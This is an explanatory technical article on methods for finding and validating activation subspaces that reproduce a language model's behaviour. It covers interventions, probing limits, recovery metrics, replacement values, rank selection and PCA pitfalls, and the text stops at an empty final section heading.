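# Finding activation subspaces that reproduce a neural network's behaviour: methods and validation

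## Activations, subspaces and what it means to reproduce a behaviour

An activation subspace is a set of directions in the space of a neural network's internal states. It reproduces a behaviour if the network still shows that behaviour when a researcher keeps only the part of the internal state along those directions and replaces the rest with uninformative values. In a large language model, the internal state at one point of the computation has thousands of coordinates, but one or two directions are enough for some tasks. Searching for such subspaces is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its outputs.

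Researchers want these subspaces mostly because they narrow a problem down. Finding a subspace at a given layer helps researchers decide where to look for a mechanism, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of localisation as a standard first step before attempts to edit or steer a model. A small subspace is also easier to study, since researchers can plot activations directly in two dimensions but not in 4,096. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that language models pass information from earlier to later layers through low-rank subspaces, including one in GPT-2 with only three dimensions. A more ambitious hope is that, if a few coordinates carry the information that determines the output, researchers can use them to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. However, Barez and colleagues caution that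 locating information does not explain how the network computes it, and that transformers often hold the same information in several places.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and outputs a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The list a layer outputs for a given input is the network's activation at that layer, called a "hidden" activation if the layer lies between input and output. Because the weights are the same for every input, any information the network computes about a particular input must be in its activations.

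A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which compute a separate activation at every token position. Qwen3-8B, one of two models in Kean and Boix-Adsera's *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), has 36 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. A 20-token prompt produces 720 activations, counting one per position after each layer.

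Each layer of a transformer adds to the activation rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer, the activation at a position equals the vector that first encoded the token there plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention modules mostly bring in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons transform what is already at the position. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

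Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it. A layer can also write along directions that some later layers read and others do not. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no general reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself, and it makes more sense to search over directions.

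### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector u of length 1. The coordinate of the activation h along u is the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Directions are orthonormal if they are all at right angles to one another. If k orthonormal directions are the columns of a matrix U, the vectors made by scaling and adding those columns form a subspace of rank k.

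The part of h inside the subspace is its projection, UUᵀh, which is the point in the subspace nearest to h. Multiplying h by Uᵀ gives k coordinates, and multiplying those by U returns to the full space. The remainder, (I − UUᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, is perpendicular to the subspace. Rotating the columns of U within the subspace changes U but not UUᵀ, so the projection depends only on the subspace.

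The oldest way to choose directions from data is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that these directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and that the first k of them span the k-dimensional subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the centred data. In their example of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each, the first component, roughly overall size, accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variance and the second, an aspect of shape, for 16.7 per cent, so a two-dimensional plot keeps over 95 per cent of it. Applied to activations, PCA finds the directions along which they vary most, but it doesn't take into account how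 later layers use that variation.

### Retaining, removing and swapping

To test a subspace, a researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, overwrites the activation, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Three ways of overwriting are common. Here, h is the current activation, m is a fixed reference activation (usually a mean over many inputs), and h′ is the activation the same network computes on another input.

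- **Retain:** h becomes m + UUᵀ(h − m). The part inside the subspace stays, and everything else takes its value from m.
- **Remove:** h becomes m + (I − UUᵀ)(h − m). The part inside the subspace takes its value from m, and everything else stays.
- **Swap:** h becomes h + UUᵀ(h′ − h). The part inside the subspace comes from the other input, and everything else stays.

Kean and Boix-Adsera set m to the mean activation over neutral text in both the retain and remove formulas, and they apply the retain formula at every token position. Researchers often write "ablate" for remove, and "interchange intervention" or "patching" for swap.

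For a two-dimensional example, let h = (3, 4), m = (1, 0) and h′ = (5, 0), and let the subspace be spanned by u = (0.6, 0.8). The vector u has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

To retain, we start from h − m = (2, 4). Its coordinate along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so its projection onto u is 4.4u = (2.64, 3.52). Adding m back gives (3.64, 3.52). To remove, we subtract this projection from (2, 4), which leaves (−0.64, 0.48), and add m to get (0.36, 0.48). To swap, we start from h′ − h = (2, −4). Its coordinate along u is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, so its projection is −2u = (−1.2, −1.6). Adding that to h gives (1.8, 2.4).

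The formulas are easier to read off from coordinates along u and along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6):

| Activation | Vector | Along u | Perpendicular to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current input, h | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Reference, m | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Other input, h′ | (5, 0) | 3 | −4 |
| After retaining | (3.64, 3.52) | 5 | −0.8 |
| After removing | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.6 | 0 |
| After swapping | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0 |

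Each intervention in the table keeps one coordinate of h and replaces the other. Removing is a swap that uses the reference activation instead of the other input's activation.

Swapping activations between inputs shows why the choice of directions matters. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees into two hidden units, adds the units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. When p is false and q is true, the units hold (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". When both are true, the units hold (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, so the answer is "true". If the first unit represented p, copying its value from the second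 case into the first would change the answer to "true". But the copy gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still "false". Swapping the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead changes the answer to "true", as it should. The network represents p separately from q, but along a direction that combines both units. The same paper introduces distributed alignment search, which finds such directions by training.

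A subspace is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour persists when we keep only the activations' component in that subspace, and necessary if removing that component destroys the behaviour. Neither result alone shows whether the network ordinarily uses the subspace, because overwriting an activation can produce one that the network would never compute, and its effect on later layers may differ from what happens in a normal run.

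### Why decoding is not enough

Probing is a simpler way to connect activations with information, but it does not show that a subspace reproduces a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and learns from labelled examples to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each possible label. If it succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from the activation, and the probe's weights give a candidate direction.

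But a network may not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that probing can reveal a correlation between activations and a property but leaves open whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the analogy of a pond. The right apparatus might recover a word from the ripples that its letters make on the water, but this would be no evidence that the pond represents the word.

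Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network in which a probe can decode information from a unit that has no effect on the output. The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly. If that unit is treated as a rank-1 subspace, removing it never changes the output. Retaining it alone makes the output the same for every input, because the middle unit stays at its reference value. The subspace is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the network's behaviour, which probe accuracy could not have revealed.

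Such cases also arise in trained networks without anyone designing them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers (transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens) trained to count objects. At the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, yet swapping those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. At middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped answers even though probes recovered little about the count. A location can therefore affect the answer even when a probe does poorly there. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many learned features and ranked them in two ways, by how heavily a probe weighted them and by how strongly a small push along each one moved the model's preference between "True" and "False". Many of the features that the probe relied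 on appeared to be readouts with little influence on the answer. This agrees with the last-layer result in vision transformers, though a small push is a weaker test than a swap.

Better probing practice cannot show that a network uses the information a probe decodes. A probe with enough freedom can fit noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. This comparison catches overfitting, but it doesn't detect when information is present and no later layer uses it. A monitor that only has to flag a suspicious state can work with any decodable information, but a claim that a subspace reproduces a behaviour needs an intervention to support it.

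### What counts as reproducing

The loosest standard is that the network gives the same answers with and without the intervention. Researchers run it both ways on a set of questions and compare its top choices or its accuracy. The comparison is easy to interpret, but it can miss large changes in confidence. If the probability of the top answer falls from 99 to 51 per cent, the network still gives the same answer.

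A stricter standard compares whole output distributions, usually by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the intact network gives to output x, and Q(x) the probability after the intervention, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and exchanging P and Q generally changes it. Suppose there are two possible answers and the intervention moves their probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). The top answer is the same, but the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23 nats. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) flips the answer at a cost of less than 0.001 nats. Neither measure can stand in for the other.

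Both of these look at the network's outputs on ordinary inputs. Swapping is especially useful for testing whether the network also responds to a change as some account of its mechanism predicts. Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by first computing x + y and then adding z. If a subspace carries x + y, then taking its contents from a run on (4, 5, 6) and putting them into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A subspace that carried the final total would produce 15. The subspace for the total would pass a retention test on every input, because the output depends only on the total, while the subspace for x + y would fail because it lacks z. Which subspace is better depends on whether the goal is to preserve the outputs or to locate an intermediate step.

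Any standard for reproducing a behaviour applies to one behaviour at a time. Kean and Boix-Adsera's minimal viable subspace method is designed to find the lowest-rank subspace that preserves performance on a task. When they kept only two directions in Qwen3-8B and one in Google's Gemma-4-12B, both models still judged simple logical arguments almost as accurately as before, but their next-token predictions on ordinary text moved far from those of the intact models. Removing these directions instead reduced logical accuracy to chance and barely changed the text predictions.

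## What to fix before the search: behaviour, layer, replacement value and rank

Before searching for a subspace, a researcher has to choose which prompts to use, how to score the output, where to intervene, what values replace the discarded activity, and how many directions to allow. Each choice can change the result even if the network stays the same. Someone who makes these choices after seeing results can often find a combination that passes, so Barez and colleagues recommend first specifying the model, layers and behaviours, together with a test suite and clear success criteria.

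### Prompts and held-out splits

In practice, a behaviour is a distribution of prompts plus a rule for scoring the replies. Kean and Boix-Adsera built their logic task from every combination of 14 phrasings of a rule, 8 argument forms, 48 sets of content and 2 vocabularies, one of real words and one of invented words, then removed a few faulty items, leaving 10,720. Half the arguments are valid both when the rule contains a negation and when it doesn't, so a subspace that carried only the presence of "not" would do no better than chance.

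In one of their control tasks, the model judges whether a statement follows from a chain of rules about invented categories. An early version lacked such balancing. Every false statement named a category that the premises never mentioned, so the rule "answer true if the word appears above" got all 800 items right. Qwen3-8B scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 on the repaired one. A subspace found with the early version could have passed every test while encoding only whether a word had appeared.

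Researchers have to set test prompts aside before the search, because a subspace has many free parameters that can be fitted to the training prompts. A rank-k subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) of them, or 8,188 for two directions in 4,096 dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed three test sets of 256 items each: new content in familiar phrasings, three phrasings not used in the search, and invented words. If a researcher also uses a test set to pick the layer or rank, the final score should come from another set.

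Researchers must also decide whether to include prompts that the intact network gets wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true/false judgements in four language models, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. They kept a pair only if the intact model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs in their main experiments. This filtering makes any damage easier to see, but the findings then apply only to questions the model already answers correctly, and that set differs from model to model.

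### Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence

Besides accuracy and KL divergence, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the score a language model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Ahmad and colleagues average over up to five spellings of "true" and of "false" before subtracting, so the result doesn't depend on capitalisation or a leading space.

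The three measures can disagree. Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens and "True" is correct:

| Case | Logits (True, False, other) | Answer | Logit difference | KL from intact (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, 2, 0 | True | 3 | 0 |
| "True" falls | 2.5, 2, 0 | True | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| "Other" rises | 5, 2, 7 | other | 3 | 2.03 |
| "True" rises | 8, 2, 0 | True | 6 | 0.11 |

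Accuracy does not detect the loss of confidence when "True" falls. The logit difference does not detect the failure when "other" rises, because it compares only two tokens. KL divergence from the intact network detects all three changes, but it has no sign, so it also increases when the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. To score well on it, a subspace must also reproduce the intact network's mistakes. That is reasonable when the goal is to reproduce behaviour, but it can mislead someone looking for whatever supports correct answers.

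KL divergence also needs a reference value to be interpretable. If the intact network puts almost all its probability on one of two answers and the intervention makes them equally likely, the divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A value of 0.6 on such a task therefore means that most of the behaviour has been lost. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained their subspaces on KL divergence at the last position of the prompt and evaluated them by accuracy. One position was enough because each answer was a single digit. For longer answers, the divergence would need to be measured at every generated token.

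### The recovery score

Accuracy is hard to compare between tasks because guessing already earns part of it. A fairer score would be 0 at chance accuracy c and 1 at intact accuracy a₀, and would rise in a straight line between them. That line has slope 1/(a₀ − c), so for accuracy a after the intervention,

recovery = (a − c) / (a₀ − c).

On the repaired deduction task, where chance is 0.5, intact accuracy is 0.736 for Qwen3-8B and 0.989 for Gemma-4-12B, which is 0.236 and 0.489 above chance. If an intervention lowers both accuracies by 0.1, recovery is 0.58 for Qwen but 0.80 for Gemma, because the same drop removes a larger share of Qwen's above-chance accuracy.

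Dividing by intact accuracy without subtracting chance overstates how much of the behaviour is preserved. The sufficiency score that Barez and colleagues propose is performance after the intervention divided by intact performance. If performance is measured as plain accuracy, Qwen would score 0.68 and Gemma 0.51 even if the intervention reduced them to guessing. The recovery score would be zero for both.

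Recovery becomes unstable when the intact network scores barely above chance. Qwen scored 0.540 on a two-option pattern-completion task, only 0.04 above chance. On a test of 256 items, one answer would change recovery by about 0.1, and the standard error of the accuracy would be about 0.03, most of that 0.04 gap. Kean and Boix-Adsera treat Qwen's results on this task as uninterpretable. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that such scores can go far above 1 or below 0 when the denominator is small.

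A negative score can also be informative. Kean and Boix-Adsera count any reply outside the permitted labels as wrong, so accuracy can fall below chance when an intervention makes the model give such replies. Rounding negative values up to zero would hide the difference between a network that guesses and one that no longer follows the answer format.

### Layer and token positions

The test is too easy at some layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) copied activations between inputs in Mamba-130M, a small language model that processes text in sequence without attention. Copying the activation at the answer position after the last block transferred the other input's answer perfectly, but this was guaranteed because only a normalisation step and the conversion to token scores remain. One block earlier, the model still combines the copied activation with information from the rest of the input, so the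 near-complete transfer there was informative.

Low rank is also easy to achieve at the end of a network. Apart from the normalisation step, the logit difference between two answers is the dot product of the final activation with one fixed vector, so a single direction can carry the choice between them once the network has computed it. This is one reason to be careful about treating a low rank in the last layers as a discovery about reasoning, including in the logic study, where the required rank fell with depth.

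In earlier layers, the information behind an answer may still be spread over several token positions. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) switched off attention from a chosen layer onwards while the model added three-digit numbers. Accuracy collapsed when attention was switched off from layer 16 or earlier, but hardly changed when it was switched off from layer 17 or later. By layer 17, the last position held all the information needed for the answer. Intervening on that position alone at a much earlier layer would not change the digit information at the other positions, and later attention modules could still copy it to the last position.

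Restricting activations to a subspace at every token position is a much stricter test than restricting them only at the last. For a 20-token prompt in a model of width 4,096, a layer passes on 81,920 numbers. Restricting every position to two directions leaves 40 numbers free to vary with the input, while restricting only the last position leaves 77,826. If the behaviour survives when only the last position of a middle layer is restricted, later layers may be using information from the other positions. Success with every position restricted rules out that explanation.

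Intervening at every position is also a harder test because one subspace has to work at the positions that hold the premises as well as the one that produces the answer, which can raise the required rank. If the test removes the subspace instead, removing it only at the last position may have no effect because attention brings the information back from other positions. Removing it everywhere may cause damage at positions where the same directions are used for something else.

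### The replacement value

The replacement value matters most when a researcher keeps only a small subspace and replaces the rest of the activation. If the subspace has two of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, the replacement value fills the other 4,094. Common replacement values are zero, the mean over the task's own prompts, the mean over unrelated text, and the activation from a randomly chosen input.

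Zero is a simple replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. The network may never produce an activation of all zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention module, into its average over prompts and the deviation from that average on the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average, setting the output to zero can destroy a behaviour even when the deviation carried nothing relevant to it.

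The replacement mean depends on which inputs are averaged. The mean activation over logic prompts may already encode that the model should answer "1" or "2". The retained subspace then only has to encode which answer is right, and a lower rank may be enough. Kean and Boix-Adsera used a mean over neutral text, which doesn't encode the answer format, so their subspaces had to encode both the format and the verdict. When the subspace is removed instead, the task mean has the advantage of preserving the format, so accuracy is less likely to fall only because the model stopped giving permitted answers.

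Activations from other inputs have realistic values, but they bring in content from those inputs. They can also combine with the retained part to produce a mixture that no ordinary input would. Results depend on which input was drawn, so a researcher needs to average over many draws or use the same draw when comparing two conditions.

Ahmad and colleagues put these choices on a single scale. They studied individual neurons that carry much of a model's true/false verdict. Let a be a neuron's value on one statement and a′ its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. Replacing a with v gives a "dose" of

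λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, −1 gives it the other statement's value, and 0 puts it halfway between the two, where it favours neither statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, far beyond the −1 that would swap in the false statement's value. It gives the false statement a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal the experiment was supposed to remove.

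A mean gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but the dose can still be far from 0 for individual pairs. If the two values are 4.1 and 3.9 and the mean over all statements is 4.5, the true statement gets a dose of +5. For 68 of 81 later directions in the four models, the effect on the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1. The replacement value therefore affects both what the experiment removes and how the rest of the network responds.

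In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested how much the replacement value matters when components are kept and when they are removed. He trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and traced which neurons and attention channels contributed to individual predictions. Keeping only those components preserved 33 per cent of predictions when everything else was replaced with zeros, 5 per cent with means, and 3 per cent with values from other inputs. Removing the same components changed 81, 74 and 75 per cent of predictions, in the same order of replacements. Oskin explains that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's logit. Replacing it with zeros removes that effect and can leave the logit higher than in the intact model, so the high score with zeros was partly a result of the replacement value.

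In earlier studies, the choice of replacement value mattered to varying degrees. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A baseline that ranked attention heads by removing them one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with values from other inputs, and 0.753 with means. The choice hardly mattered in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. In *Thinking Sparks!*, replacing either of two sets of heads with means lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, which made the sets hard to tell apart.

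These studies replaced the values of neurons and heads. A learned subspace combines many coordinates, but the same problem applies because keeping only a low-rank subspace means replacing even more of the activation. A sufficiency claim is more convincing if it holds with both a neutral mean and activations from unrelated inputs as replacements, and suspect if it holds only with zeros.

### Sweeping the rank

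Some methods learn the rank during training. Otherwise, a researcher repeats the search at several ranks k, plots recovery on held-out prompts against k, and takes the smallest k at which recovery reaches a chosen threshold.

The required rank can depend on the recovery threshold. If recovery is 0.41, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.97 at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, a threshold of 0.85 gives a required rank of 2, and a threshold of 0.95 gives 8. Barez and colleagues note that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration against data. At the least, a threshold shouldn't separate ranks whose recovery differs by less than the sampling error. For a two-choice task with near-perfect intact accuracy and 256 test items, the standard error of recovery is about 0.02 at the top of this range. Publishing recovery at every rank tested lets readers apply their own threshold.

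The smallest passing rank is an upper bound on the true minimum. Kean and Boix-Adsera define it as the lowest rank among the subspaces they fitted, and a better search might find a lower one. A failed fit doesn't prove that the rank was too small, because training can stall. At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, their ordinary training stalled at a divergence of about 0.67 nats, close to guessing. When they fixed two of the directions in advance and trained the rest, the divergence fell to 0.0034 nats at the same total rank.

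Keeping more directions doesn't always help. *SymTorch* (2026) compressed the input and output of a multi-layer perceptron using principal components. With the number of input components fixed, perplexity first fell and then rose as the number of output components increased. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Oskin similarly found that keeping a set of 434 components preserved more predictions than keeping a set of 720. An added direction may restore activity that, in the intact network, is cancelled by activity in directions still missing. A researcher who stops at the first failure, or assumes that every rank above a passing one will also pass, may therefore draw the curve wrongly.

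### How many dimensions ordinary text needs

One or two directions were enough for the logic task but far too few for ordinary text, which draws on vocabulary, grammar, facts and much else. Work on compressing language models gives a rough idea of how many directions ordinary text requires.

SliceGPT, a compression method from 2024, works through a model one layer at a time. It runs PCA on the layer's activations over sample text, keeps the directions with the most variance, and deletes the rest from the model's weights. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) measured SliceGPT's effect on perplexity over Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

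| Model | Intact | 10% of directions deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 6.82 | 8.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 11.29 | 19.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 16.36 | 23.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 20.42 | 23.39 |

Deleting 10 per cent of the directions in Llama-3.1-8B raises its loss by about 0.25 nats per token, and deleting 30 per cent raises it by about 1.13. The loss rises much less in Llama-2-7B, which has the same width, so width alone does not determine how many directions a model needs. Moriello and colleagues propose a method that adjusts the model for several widths at once, but when 30 per cent of the directions are deleted, it lowers the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B only from 19.41 to 18.91.

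These figures overstate what a single layer needs. SliceGPT cuts throughout the network, and *IntraSlice* (2026) notes that the resulting shifts pass to later layers through the residual stream. SliceGPT also chooses directions by variance and sets the deleted part to zero. A subspace trained to preserve the output at one layer, with a suitable reference activation, could be much smaller. The compression results show that keeping most of the directions can still damage text prediction, but they do not give the minimum number needed.

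Compression also affects tasks unequally, and the choice of recovery score changes how large the damage looks. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) tested SVD-LLM, a method that uses activations to choose low-rank versions of the weight matrices. At 40 per cent compression, Llama-2-7B fell from 78.07 to 60.94 per cent on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, and from 68.25 to 16.17 per cent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The compressed model keeps 0.78 of the original PIQA accuracy, but only 0.39 after subtracting the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Recovery on LAMBADA is 0.24 with or without this correction, because guessing earns almost nothing there.

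Variance gives no direct way to choose the rank for a layer. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) counted the principal components needed inside the multi-layer perceptrons of 58 models and found that the middle layers needed the most. *IntraSlice* counted the components that hold 99 per cent of the activations' total squared size. That count was high at the input, dropped sharply over the first few layers, then recovered slowly. A few very large coordinates dominated the total and caused the drop, so the drop does not show that those layers needed less information.

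### Low-rank readouts

Another line of evidence comes from lenses, which predict a model's final output directly from an intermediate activation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) cites a result that a lens with a rank of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's width can match a full-rank lens. This suggests, but does not establish, that a subspace of that size could reproduce the model's predictions.

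The formula for the lens shows why this doesn't follow. The lens changes an activation h into

(I + A)h + b,

and passes the result to the model's final normalisation and output step. A is the matrix with low rank. The identity matrix I still lets the whole of h through. At the last layer, A can be zero and the lens will reproduce the output exactly, yet retaining a subspace of rank zero there would erase everything about the input. Lombardo and colleagues themselves state that the result does not imply that h is low-rank. The 3 to 10 per cent describes the size of a correction to the activation, so it sets no limit on the rank needed for retention.

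The rank a readout needs can depend on the layer, which is useful to know when planning a search. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, at ranks from 1 to 384. At rank 64, or about 8 per cent of the width, the lens agreed with a full-rank lens on the top token 88.8 per cent of the time at the last layer and 56.7 per cent of the time at the first.

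They also compared a lens trained at rank 64 with one trained at full rank and then truncated to rank 64. For the last layer, the lens trained at rank 64 came within 7 per cent of the full-rank lens's KL divergence, whereas truncation raised the divergence by 54 per cent. A matrix can therefore look high-rank even when a different, low-rank matrix performs nearly as well. Similarly, an activation subspace found by truncation may need more directions than one trained at the target rank.

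### Curved features

The required rank can also exceed the number of quantities a network tracks. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes feature manifolds, curved low-dimensional shapes in activation space that correspond to a concept. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle and compute which day comes five days after Friday by rotating around it.

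A day has one degree of freedom, its angle θ, but its position on the circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and space them evenly, keeping only the cosine gives the same value to days 1 and 6, days 2 and 5, and days 3 and 4. A different single direction might separate all seven days, but the rotation would still need both coordinates, because the new cosine after turning by an angle φ is cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ. Replacing the missing coordinate with its mean also moves most days off the circle and towards its centre, where no ordinary day lies.

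Numbers can take up even more dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports earlier findings that three language models place whole numbers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that swapping activations confirmed the helix's role in addition and subtraction. Representing a single number this way takes eight linear dimensions: one for the steady rise along the helix, two each for the periods of 5, 10 and 100, and one for the period of 2, which needs only one because whole numbers alternate between even and odd.

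Other curves have no exact period. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model counts characters to decide where to break a line. The count is one-dimensional, but the curve that represents it "ripples" through a subspace of several dimensions. This bending can keep neighbouring counts further apart without making the activations much larger.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension count local degrees of freedom, so they can be much lower than the rank a linear method needs. A shape with about 20 degrees of freedom can still extend in hundreds of directions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20 to 22 in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, close to its peak in smaller models with a half or a third of the width. A required rank of 2 may mean two separate variables or a single variable on a circle. Recovery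 may stay low at rank 1 and jump at rank 2, so a sweep should include neighbouring small ranks.

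## Subspaces computed from activation variance and from gradients

Some methods find a candidate subspace without any training. A researcher records activations, or the gradients of an output score with respect to them, builds a matrix from these recordings, and takes the subspace spanned by its top eigenvectors. This needs little computation, but the network can reproduce its original behaviour very poorly when the researcher keeps only the part of the activations that lies in the subspace.

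### PCA step by step

A PCA search at one layer goes as follows:

1. Run the network on n prompts and record the activation at the chosen layer and token positions.
2. Compute the mean activation m and subtract it from every recorded activation.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix A and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD), A = WSVᵀ. The columns of V are orthonormal directions in activation space, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values in falling order.
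4. Take the first k columns of V as the subspace. The variance along each column is its squared singular value divided by n.
5. Retain this subspace, with m as the reference activation, and measure recovery on held-out prompts.

If the researcher skips the subtraction in step 2, the first direction may point towards the mean, which is the same for every input.

The later layers are not used until step 5, after the directions are fixed, so the chosen directions may not affect the output. For example, suppose a layer's activation is h = (a, b, 10c), where a, b and c are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The network outputs "yes" if the first coordinate is positive and "no" otherwise. The coordinates have variances of 1, 1 and 100, so the top principal component is the third coordinate, with 98 per cent of the variance. The mean is zero, so retaining only this component turns h into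 (0, 0, 10c). The network then gives the same output for every input, and recovery is zero. Removing the component gives (a, b, 0), which discards 98 per cent of the variance without changing any output.

Adding a second component may not help. Since a and b have equal variance, so does every direction in their plane, and chance differences in the sample determine which one PCA selects. If that direction is within 45 degrees of the first axis, retaining it restores every answer. Beyond 45 degrees, the sign of the first coordinate depends on b, and accuracy stays at 50 per cent. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance before running PCA doesn't solve this, because all three coordinates then have equal variance.

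### An easy feature and a hard one

Trained networks can behave the same way. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer perceptron to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs: an easy one, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on held-out data.

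They then retained only the top principal components of the layer before the output. With two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one. The demonstration used a single small network, but the two features were statistically independent and each determined one output, so the easy feature's larger variance did not come from a larger role in the behaviour.

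This difference in variance arose during training. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, and adding more easy features moved the hard one into later principal components. The number of components PCA needs to capture a behaviour therefore depends partly on what else the network has learned.

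A feature that takes up little variance can still strongly influence a network's answers. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along the direction for one feature, they could flip every answer about that feature without changing answers about the other. The hard feature, which took up less variance, needed a smaller push. Skipping the high-variance directions does not solve the problem in general, because the bias can reverse. In one experiment on image networks with residual connections, shape took up more variance than colour, although the networks learned shape more slowly. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that low variance could explain why SVD-simplified models sometimes fail on harder inputs.

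### The low rank of attention outputs

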